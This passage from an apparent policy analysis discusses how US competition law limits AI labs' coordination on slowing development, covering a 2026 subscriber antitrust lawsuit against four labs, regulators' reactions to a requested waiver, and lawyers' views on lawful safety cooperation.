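Competition law also restricts what American labs may tell each other. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and the endorsements that followed it, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers also cite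 the employees' statement from July as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the antitrust complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The suit does not establish that an agreement existed. But if such statements can serve as evidence of one, labs have a reason to say less about their intentions, which would make them harder to predict.

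In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). So at least these three labs were already in private contact before their leaders spoke on 12 September, and an outsider would have been wrong to treat the leaders' statements as independent.

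The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Competition law generally treats exchanging future plans as more suspect than reporting what a company has already done. A lab that announces it stopped training last week therefore takes less legal risk than one that tells its competitors it will stop next month if they do. The conditional offer would be more useful for arranging a joint pause, but the announcement is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh's labs need to learn.

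Amodei wanted the government to grant an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss the pace of AI development, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own way to structure safety talks.

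Some lawyers think labs can cooperate a good deal without an antitrust waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already allow joint safety work, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough for labs to share test methods and reports of past incidents. Rivals would most like to know when a lab will train its next model, but guidance is less likely to protect an agreement on that timing.
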